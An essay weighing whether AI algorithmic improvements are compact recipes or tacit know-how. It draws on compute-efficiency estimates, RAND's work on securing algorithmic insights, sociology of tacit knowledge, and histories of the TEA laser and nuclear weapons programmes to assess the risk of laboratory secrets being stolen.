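# Are AI algorithmic improvements recipes or know-how? The evidence and what it means for security policy

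## What an algorithmic improvement is and why it is hard to guard

Developers build an AI model from three inputs. Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform, data is the text, images and other material the model learns from, and algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working system. An algorithmic improvement is a method that makes the training or use of AI more efficient or more capable, so that a laboratory gets a stronger model from the same chips and data. Competitors and foreign governments have reason to want such methods, and people in the field disagree about how easily they could copy them. Some methods may be recipes, meaning written descriptions that a competent outside team can use to reproduce the result without the authors' help. Others may depend on know-how, which is everything else a team needs to make a method work, whether or not anyone could write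 it down.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, voiced both views within a few months. In March 2025, while discussing Chinese industrial espionage at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US foreign-policy institute, he said of US companies' algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the transcript of CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He thought the thieves might already be succeeding, and he wanted more help from the US government.

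In August 2025 John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, raised that remark with Amodei on the podcast Cheeky Pint and asked how an AI company can keep a commercial lead. Amodei granted that some secrets are like that, but said that as the field matures, more depends on "know-how and ability to build complex objects". Simple ideas, such as a small change to the transformer (the network design behind most language models), "tend to be independently discovered or anyone knows them before too long". He thought a company could defend engineering that is hard or tedious to implement, which a group holds collectively and so leaks less easily. He added that leaks still happen and that Anthropic still wants to prevent them, for commercial and national security reasons.

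Both statements can be true, since a laboratory may hold secrets of either kind. Amodei also made them for different purposes, in March to ask a government for protection against spies and in August to explain why a company's lead could last. He identified no specific secret on either occasion. The balance between the two kinds still matters for policy. One person can give away a secret of a few lines by repeating it, which is a reason to control information tightly. If rivals will soon find the same thing for themselves, control will delay them only briefly. If the value lies in collective know-how, a thief who has the documents may still be unable to use them.

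### Effective compute

Researchers usually measure the value of a method by how much compute it saves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines one algorithm as two times better than another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for a training run of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the single additions and multiplications that chips carry out), and a researcher finds a method that halves the compute needed at every level of performance. The laboratory can now build the model it had planned with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or use all 10²⁵ FLOP to build a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method. Without adding any chips, the laboratory has doubled its effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it.

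In practice, laboratories spend all of the savings and more. Amodei told the CFR audience that the cost of a model of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, while spending on models rises roughly tenfold, because larger models become worth buying as capability gets cheaper.

Gains from several methods do not simply multiply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a set of improvements one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold saving over an older network design, but the combined improvements delivered a 7.9-fold saving. An additional improvement is therefore usually worth less to a laboratory that already uses many others than to a team that uses none of them.

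DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a public example of how large such gains can be. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from the research institute Epoch AI, credits three techniques with making DeepSeek v3 the best open pretrained model of its time on a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best. One technique compresses what the model must keep in memory about earlier text, another refines how the model routes each piece of text to a small part of the network, and the third trains the model to predict several pieces of text ahead. The comparison is between two whole models with different training data, so it does not isolate how much the techniques contributed.

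### How fast methods improve

The historical estimate comes from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error, N the number of parameters in the model, D the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. N and D each have an efficiency factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication, and the rate of algorithmic progress is calculated from that growth. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly five to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8-fold a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). This estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text, and leaves out everything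 developers do to a model afterwards.

More recent estimates run from under twofold to sixtyfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one capability scale drawn from 38 benchmarks, and then modelled capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in scale. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The plausible range is from one (no progress at all) to 50. It is so wide because k sits in the denominator of an exponent: the Llama 2 models imply about fourfold a year and the Llama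 3.1 models about twentyfold. The authors are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found no strong reason to drop it. When they looked only at the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central figure rose to ninefold, with a range of three to 40.

Other estimates differ partly because they measure other things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each capability level. The sixtyfold figure depends on the author's subjective weighting of those levels. This estimate is the most relevant to secrecy because it describes how little compute followers need to reach a level that someone has already attained, but it cannot distinguish followers who copied the method from those who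 worked it out themselves.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the price of running models to estimate progress at about threefold a year. It includes only open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the falling price of hardware. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6-fold when data and model size stay fixed. The gap between that figure and the others is consistent with Epoch AI's suspicion, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms. Epoch also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

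Rough rates of progress can indicate how much time a stolen method saves. If methods improve threefold a year, one that halves the compute needed equals between seven and eight months of ordinary progress. At sixfold it equals less than five months, and at 1.6-fold about a year and a half. These estimates assume that the thief would otherwise have kept pace with the field, and that the method works as well on the thief's budget as on the inventor's.

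The assumption about budgets is doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues found that most refinements to the transformer since 2017 each save less than half the compute, and that their benefit does not change with scale. Two larger changes help more at larger scales. The first was the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time. The transformer's advantage was about eightfold at a loose quality threshold, 29-fold at a stricter one that takes more compute to reach, and about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. The second was the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which holds that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the paper could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since the largest network in the experiments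 had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. If it holds, the most valuable methods are far more useful to a thief with many chips than to one with few.

### What counts as a method

The fullest attempt to treat such methods as something to secure is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026). It defines "algorithmic insights" as new techniques, methods or design know-how that make an AI system materially better, whether more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition includes both an idea and its practical implementation. It excludes chips, raw datasets, trained models and general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. Because the definition covers both recipes and know-how, it does not settle which of the two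 algorithmic improvements are.

Sources differ on whether better data counts as an algorithmic improvement. Epoch AI, in *AI software progress*, counts it among the efficiency gains, whereas RAND counts a new way of cleaning or selecting data but not the resulting dataset. A thief who takes the cleaning method without the finished dataset still has to run it over a very large body of text.

RAND sorts the methods by the stage at which developers apply them:

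- Pretraining and training-time methods change what developers train or how they train it. Examples are the transformer itself, optimisers (the procedures that adjust the model's numbers during training), scaling laws and data strategies.
- Post-training methods improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.
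- Inference and deployment methods make a finished model cheaper, faster or better in use. Quantisation, for instance, stores the model's numbers with fewer digits, and prompting techniques draw better answers from a model without changing it.

The categories are not sharply divided. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, appears under inference in the main text and under training in the appendix. The categories still show how much the historical estimate leaves out, because halving every eight months describes only pretraining. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that post-training and inference methods may also need separate security attention, because a small team can apply them to a publicly available model without paying for a training run.

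Methods within one class can differ greatly in how easily they leak. RAND lists six properties that affect this, including size, access, medium and observability. Size is the amount of information in the method. One person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode, but a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines is harder to take. Access is the number of people who need the method for their work, often including the engineers who run it as well as the researchers who found it. Medium is the form the method takes: source code, a design document, a slide for management, or the memory of staff, some of it tacit knowledge that they have not put into words. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product. A subtle training trick may be undetectable, whereas the general idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was obvious to anyone who saw one.

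RAND treats size, access, medium and observability as the baseline for security. It describes transferability and shelf life as unrelated to security but relevant to a method's value to an adversary. A transferable method works across model families, chips and tasks, which makes it more valuable than a niche technique. Shelf life is how long a method gives its holder an advantage before something better replaces it or a rival finds it independently, and RAND thinks this can range from weeks to years. RAND also says shelf life should inform spending on protection, so "unrelated to security" is an odd label for it. Amodei's August argument about simple ideas is about shelf life, because guarding an idea that rivals will find within months can gain only those months.

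### Methods and model weights

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are stored in a file. A company can keep that file on a few servers, bar it from laptops and watch who opens it. A training technique is harder to contain because it may exist in code, in internal documentation and in its developers' memories. An adversary can copy the code, steal the documentation or get a developer to talk about the technique. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined each of their five security levels by the protection of a whole organisation, rather than assigning particular controls to particular kinds of method. They judge that completely isolating methods would be extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. Guarding methods also requires guarding weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

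A thief who steals a model's weights can run and adapt that model at once without doing any research, but gets only that model. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on. RAND gives the example of RLHF. An adversary who had obtained it before publication would not have gained a model to deploy, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more usable. To get that benefit, the adversary would have needed chips, data and engineers. An adversary without them may find a stolen method hard to use, but could still sell it to someone better equipped.

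RAND sees no strong correlation between a method's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so the most valuable methods may not be bulky enough for size alone to protect them. Its example is the attention mechanism central to the transformer, which participants in a RAND workshop thought could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This assessment rests on expert judgement rather than measurement. Most of the 20 participants were security specialists, only one had expertise in AI research, and RAND did not try to quantify the harm from the theft of any particular method.

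The Chinchilla rule also supports RAND's view. It fits in one sentence, and Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that it cut the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of two to four. The success of the transformer and the Chinchilla rule shows that a valuable idea can be compact. But their inventors published the work in full, with the details of their experiments, so we can't tell how far a rival would have got with only the sentence overheard at the party. Amodei's August remarks also imply that the correlation may be changing. If simple ideas spread quickly anyway, the methods that keep their value longest will be those that are hard to build, which are also harder to steal.

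## What tacit knowledge is and how to test for it

Amodei's claim that hard engineering leaks less easily than a simple idea assumes that documents leave something out, usually called tacit knowledge. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. In one of his examples, a cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall. Polanyi worked out that, for a given lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do not know this rule, and learning it would not help anyone who cannot ride.

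In a chapter of his book *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi define explicit knowledge as what people can formulate in words or symbols, and so can store and copy without meeting. Tacit knowledge is what people have not formulated completely, and perhaps cannot. Whether they cannot formulate it or just have not matters a lot for the risk of theft.

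Harry Collins, another sociologist, separated the two in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, called the book arguably the most complete statement of what Collins means by tacit knowledge. Collins distinguished three types. One of them, relational tacit knowledge, is what people could put into words but have not because of their social relationships. For example, a scientist may answer a visitor's questions about an instrument but volunteer nothing more.

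Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins saw no deep mystery in it, since a machine could steer by Polanyi's rule. Human riders can't because they would fall before finishing the calculation.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Cycling through traffic requires it, because the rider has to judge what drivers will tolerate, which varies by place and changes over time. Taber, who reviewed the book, reports that Collins pictured individuals as parasites feeding on their society's knowledge. On this view, people acquire such knowledge by living among those who have it, and no list of rules can replace that.

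Anyone who wants to guard or steal a method also needs to know why a particular piece of knowledge is missing from the documents. There are four common reasons:

- Someone is keeping it secret.
- Nobody took the trouble to write it down, perhaps because everyone in the building knew it or because nobody realised that it mattered.
- There is too much of it. A weapons specialist whom MacKenzie and Spinardi quote called it "an infinite task" to specify everything that goes into making and using a product.
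- Nobody can put it into words.

These gaps close in different ways. A spy can supply a secret. An insider can write down what colleagues never bothered to record, if someone asks the right questions. Volume is much less of an obstacle to someone who can copy files than to someone taking notes by hand. A thief has to hire experienced people, or practise until the skill comes, only when nobody can put the knowledge into words. An outsider who fails to reproduce a result often cannot tell which gap caused the failure, so the failure alone does not prove that the missing knowledge could not be put into words.

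### Tacit, or just not written down yet?

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray thought their profession was making this mistake. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) argues that much of the knowledge people call tacit is merely uncodified. Codification, which means turning know-how into text, code or data that others can use, is an investment. Someone has to devise a vocabulary, write the manual and keep it up to date, and this is worthwhile if many people will use the manual and the practice is stable. Otherwise the knowledge stays in people's heads, although they could write it down. The paper also describes groups that have absorbed a manual so thoroughly that nobody opens it any more. An observer who sees them working without documents may wrongly conclude that their knowledge can't be written down.

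If they are right, how much of a method is written down depends on incentives, which change. A company that is hiring quickly has good reason to document its methods, and a thief can steal those documents.

Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall replied in *Why All This Fuss about Codified and Tacit Knowledge?* (2002) that codification of a skill is rarely complete. A manual can describe a practice, but its readers still need know-how of their own to carry it out. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, had already made a stronger argument using the letter x in algebra. A pupil who has memorised the steps for solving an equation must also know when one x means the same as another. An x in chalk means the same as an x in print, but x may mean different things in two different equations. Any attempt to write out the rules for this turns into something like a list of every past use of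 x, which cannot guide the next use.

Nuclear weapons laboratories offer some evidence, because they had the money to codify what their designers knew and a reason to do so, since experienced designers were few and becoming fewer. By the mid-1990s the laboratories had built design programs of up to a million lines of code. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi describe designers who insisted that these programs did not remove the need for human judgement. One designer told them he had tried to write a classified textbook and could not, because the subject was "too dynamic". His failure does not settle the dispute. A manual for a practice that keeps changing is expensive to maintain, as the economists would expect, but that does not make it impossible to write. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the boundary moves as people systematise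 skills and build them into machines.

Security policymakers need to know how much a written record would help someone who obtained it. In principle, that is measurable even if philosophers and economists don't agree about tacit knowledge.

### A reproduction test

The test is to give a competent team the complete written record of a result, keep the inventors out of reach, and measure how long the team takes to reproduce the result and what it spends. Two other figures are needed to interpret the measurement. One is the time a practised team would take to do the job again, and the other is the time the new team would take with no record at all. The share of the learning that the record replaces is then

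S = (T₀ − Tᵣ) / (T₀ − Tₚ)

where T₀ is the time without the record, Tᵣ the time with it and Tₚ the time for a practised team. Suppose a team would need 24 months on its own and 13 months with the record, while the inventors could repeat the work in two. S is then 11/22, so the record replaces half of the learning. A method with S close to one is a recipe. If S is close to zero, nearly everything of value is know-how outside the record. Most methods will fall somewhere in between, and the same calculation works with money in place of months.

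S depends on both the method and the team trying to reproduce it. Specialists in the same field can fill gaps that would stop a novice, so a document may be a recipe for a close rival but useless to everyone else. The test also needs a complete record, because if the authors held something back, it measures their secrecy as well as tacit knowledge.

Both sides must also agree on what counts as success. Pinch found a tension in Collins's work between a realist view of tacit knowledge and a constructivist view of science, in which scientists settle among themselves what an experiment has shown. If people dispute whether an experiment worked, they cannot use it to decide who has the skill. This is less of a problem with a laser or a bomb, because there is rarely much doubt about whether it worked.

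Delays can also have causes unrelated to knowledge, such as the time it takes to build a factory. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, including nuclear material, processing plants, money and institutions able to manage a large construction project.

T₀ is the hardest figure to obtain, because the same team cannot do the work both with and without the record. Historians tend to use the inventors' own time instead, which is a rough substitute because the inventors, unlike their successors, did not know that the thing would work.

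### The TEA laser

Collins's 1974 study is close to a natural experiment on written records. It traced the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that operates at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, kept it classified for two years, and announced it in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later scientists at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Building one was a small job by the standards of physics. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

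Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from an intermediary who had all the details but had never built one.

Some of the missing knowledge was secret. Scientists had written the early articles to claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British universities that saw each other as competitors let visitors look around and answered their questions, but volunteered nothing. One scientist said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth".

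In other cases the builders did not know which details mattered, so written instructions could mislead them. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. For a more complex version of the laser, a source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found such precision impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that collaboration between the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this problem.

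The early papers score close to zero on the reproduction test, partly because their authors left things out on purpose. A later article was much fuller, with scale drawings, machining instructions and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to follow it, and began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed.

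He was careful about how far the case generalised. He had chosen a new, experimental field, where tacit knowledge would be easy to see, and he did not rule out that someone could build the laser from publications. Reinvention was also possible, since one British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the complex version. The simpler version seems not to have occurred to them, which is the reverse of what we would expect from Amodei's rule of thumb that rivals soon find the simple ideas for themselves.

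Such gaps can last much longer than the two or three years of the laser study. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which is roughly how long a crystal keeps ringing after it is struck. Western scientists did not reproduce the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributed at least some of the delay to a failure to transfer tacit knowledge.

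### What Soviet spies carried

Soviet weapons scientists had a much better record to work from than the early laser builders. In June 1945, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. The Soviet scientists already had their own design, but decided that a copy would be safer. They tested the copy in 1949, after four years of work, slightly longer than the original had taken.

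The Soviet team learned from Fuchs's material which design worked. That material and an official history that the US government published in 1945 gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel. Fuchs's material could not supply an industry, trained staff or the skill to manufacture parts to the required quality. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, first asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. In an account that MacKenzie and Spinardi cite, Khariton maintained that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

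Khariton had reason to emphasise his own team's contribution. His team probably also repeated some of the work to check it, since they could not question the designers and had to consider that the stolen design might have been planted. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb without its spies, but some years later.

MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for the programmes that followed the American one, which allow a rough comparison:

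| Programme | Start to first test | Contact with an earlier design team | Began by copying a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | no | no |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | no | yes, from spies |
| United Kingdom | 1947–1952 | yes | yes, largely from memory |
| France | 1955–1960 | no | no |
| China | about 1955–1964 | no | no |

The British bomb programme is evidence that experienced people are not enough. More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave the written records behind, but they compiled a working manual from memory and set out to duplicate the American bomb. It took them five years, and the result differed from the original. An early plan for a British atomic research establishment had assumed fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. British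 scientists had to repeat some experiments because the numerical results were still at Los Alamos, so part of what they lacked was explicit knowledge. Money was also short, and other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff.

Neither the Soviet Union, which had documents but not the people, nor Britain, which had people but lacked most of the documents, was faster than the inventors. The two countries that did not start from a copy took five and about nine years, which fits the idea that a record saves some time. The dates cannot prove this, because they include the years each country spent producing nuclear material, and because the programmes differed in resources and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi rule out any conclusion about how long the design work alone takes. They also concede an important point against their own view. As far as anyone knows, every country's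 first test succeeded, although most of the programmes had little or no contact with an earlier one.

The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, did worse at first. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but relations between the two laboratories were poor. Livermore's first two tests failed in 1953, and a third in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. This was partly because the laboratory had decided not to copy what Los Alamos had done. A record of one design seems to be less useful to people who want to build a different one.

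Even a proven design can take a long time to copy. US officials said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master part of the design. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

### The Nth Country Experiment

All these programmes combined design and production. An American experiment, run by the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory from May 1964 to April 1967, looked at design alone. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory hired three physicists, D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden, who had new doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics. It asked them to design a nuclear bomb using only unclassified information.

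They apparently succeeded. A State Department notice published by the National Security Archive reported that the three, working part-time, reached a workable design in about three years. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) summarises later interviews in which participants recalled learning that their device, if built and tested, would have been as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Outsiders cannot properly check this judgement because the government has released the laboratory's report only with heavy deletions.

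The experiment did not test whether the three could build anything. In *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein objected to headlines suggesting that they had made a bomb. He pointed out that a paper design is very little compared with the work of producing the material, making the parts and assembling them safely. He also suspected that more advanced physicists, with relevant experience and some engineering and chemistry, "could be a different story".

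The experiment also differs from the reproduction test because the three had no record of an existing design to follow, only published science and the knowledge that such bombs work. That makes their success, though limited, more striking. By the mid-1960s, three newcomers could apparently overcome secrecy about the design in a few years of part-time work.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

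MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued from the history of the bomb that tacit knowledge is lost if the people who hold it die without training successors. If all nuclear weapons design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the textbooks and diagrams would survive but the skill would not. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent much of the technology, so in a qualified sense nuclear weapons would have been uninvented.

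Their evidence was the slow spread of the bomb and interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer with a background in relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Many interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress experience. However, the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend the computer programs.

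The Nth Country Experiment is weaker evidence against this argument than it first appears. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew that students had drafted roughly feasible designs from open sources. Their argument depends more on the work of turning a design into a working device, which the experiment did not include.

They qualified their own argument. Later builders would know, without spying, that the task was possible, and they could learn relevant skills in civilian industries. The designers in the interviews had mostly worked on sophisticated weapons, so their testimony may not apply to simple ones. Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote that nothing in their research ruled out people willing to take short cuts putting together a crude device reasonably quickly. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) later treated the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of a wider dismantling that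 also includes materials, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons.

Equipment can also replace some of the skill. Iraq's programme, which began in the mid-1970s, could buy computers, software and specialised machines that the first bomb-makers had to build themselves or do without. It had still not produced a weapon by 1991. An Israeli air raid had disabled a key reactor in 1981, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also point to a shortage of skilled people. The Iraqi scientists had a great deal of published knowledge and bought much of the machinery they wanted, but they still needed time to learn how to use it.

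## The argument that improvements are recipes

Some people who want tighter security at AI laboratories believe that a thief with a description of a training method would have nearly everything needed to use it. In terms of the reproduction test, they think that S is close to one. Their argument has four premises:

1. The important methods are short enough to say aloud or write on a page.
2. A competent rival can make them work from that description.
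3. They are worth a great deal of compute.
4. The rival would not soon find them unaided.

If all four are true, a leak is cheap for the thief and costly for the owner.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made most of this argument in "Lock Down the Labs", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that someone could pass many key secrets to a competitor in a short conversation, and that stealing them would be worth as much to China as having a cluster of chips at least ten times larger. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, and thought that if they kept their secrets, the lead "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute". By comparison, he guessed that US export controls on chips raise the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories about threefold.

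*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes many algorithmic secrets as "simple enough to relay verbally". In the story, Chinese intelligence steals them routinely for years, because they are easier to take than model weights and the theft is harder to detect. The scenario attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute.

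Dean (2025), one of the co-authors, gave sizes for the secrets in *Security Forecast*. He imagined ranking everything a laboratory learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top ten kilobytes. He defined a laboratory as secure if no more than one of those kilobytes leaks. A kilobyte of English is less than 200 words. He put the weights of a leading model at about two terabytes. (Dean wrote that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but these figures imply two billion times less.) He assumed that around 1,000 employees had broad access to the secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. He also assumed that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal something important. He did not estimate how much compute the secrets are worth.

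All these figures are forecasts or personal judgements, and neither Aschenbrenner nor *AI 2027* says much to defend the second premise.

### What a recipe looks like

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a good example of a compact method. DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The developer needs some way to judge whether a reward is better than the model would usually get. An older method, PPO, trains a second large network to predict the usual reward. GRPO does without this network. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the prediction. Each answer then gets a score called its advantage:

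A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose the model answers a maths question four times, and only the first and last answers are right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 and a wrong one has (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The training step therefore makes the first and fourth answers more likely and the other two less likely. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been about 1.7, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

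The full method also limits how far one step can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference model. A specialist could memorise it in a few minutes.

Even so, the formula leaves some choices open. Some programs calculate the standard deviation by dividing by G − 1 instead of G, which turns the advantages of 1 into 0.87. This hardly matters, because it shrinks every advantage by the same proportion. A more serious problem arises when all four answers are right or all four are wrong. No reward then differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. The developer therefore needs many questions that the model gets right only some of the time, and the formula doesn't help find them.

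The transformer and RLHF can also be described briefly. The transformer's central operation, attention, fits on one line: softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. It replaces the model's representation of each word with a weighted average over other words, and the model learns how to set the weights. RLHF trains one model to predict which answers people will prefer and uses its predictions as the reward for training another.

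### Are the important methods short?

A few compact examples don't prove that most important methods are short, because people choose examples that are easy to explain. Dean's ten kilobytes can't settle the question either, because every laboratory has a most useful ten kilobytes, whether they contain nearly all of the value or a hundredth of it.

Aschenbrenner compared AI labs to quantitative trading firms. Several people had told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. But a trading strategy stops making money when competitors use it too, whereas a lab whose method leaks loses only its lead and can still train models as cheaply as before. The competing trading firm also already has the systems it needs to use what it hears.

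Most of the small refinements that Gundlach and colleagues studied saved less than a factor of 1.5. If today's secrets are similar, a spy who overhears one at random will probably learn a small one. Reaching Aschenbrenner's tenfold advantage would take six methods worth 1.5 each, and more in practice because their gains overlap. Still, descriptions of 10 or 20 methods could fit in a short document, so the first premise can hold even if no single secret is worth much.

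Data is a bigger difficulty for this argument. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared two kinds of progress in small-scale pretraining. They measured model progress from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to the much newer OLMo 2, and data progress from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages linked on Reddit, to much larger modern collections with more careful filtering. Most of the gain came from the data, although they warn against concluding that work on models was much less important. One of the newer filtering techniques, training a classifier to predict which text will improve a model, is easy to describe, but its output is an enormous dataset that nobody can pass on in conversation.

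### Can a rival work from the description?

Aschenbrenner distinguished the "basic high-level idea" of a breakthrough from its "key implementation details". He guessed that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details, while a larger number need the idea. If he is right, secrets are easier to defend, but the claim that gossip at a party gives them away is weaker, because most people who could gossip would know only the idea.

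Conversations tend to leave out details such as settings. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using SGD, an old and simple optimiser, when the model processed more than 128 pieces of text at each step. Researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse than Adam, the usual choice for transformers. The paper cites later work by Srećković and colleagues, who found only a very small gap once SGD had the right settings. Someone who heard only the name of the optimiser could easily have concluded that the method didn't work. But settings are numbers that can be written down, and laboratories store them in files, so a thief who copies the files will get them.

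A written recipe can also be wrong, and a thief who steals it gets the error too. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. The Chinchilla rule replaced it in 2022. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule to small test models, a parameter count that left some out, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model.

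Companies do not get consistent results even from their own methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They modelled each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as the sum of the effects of training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model. After removing the first three effects, they found that among the ten main developers, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th.

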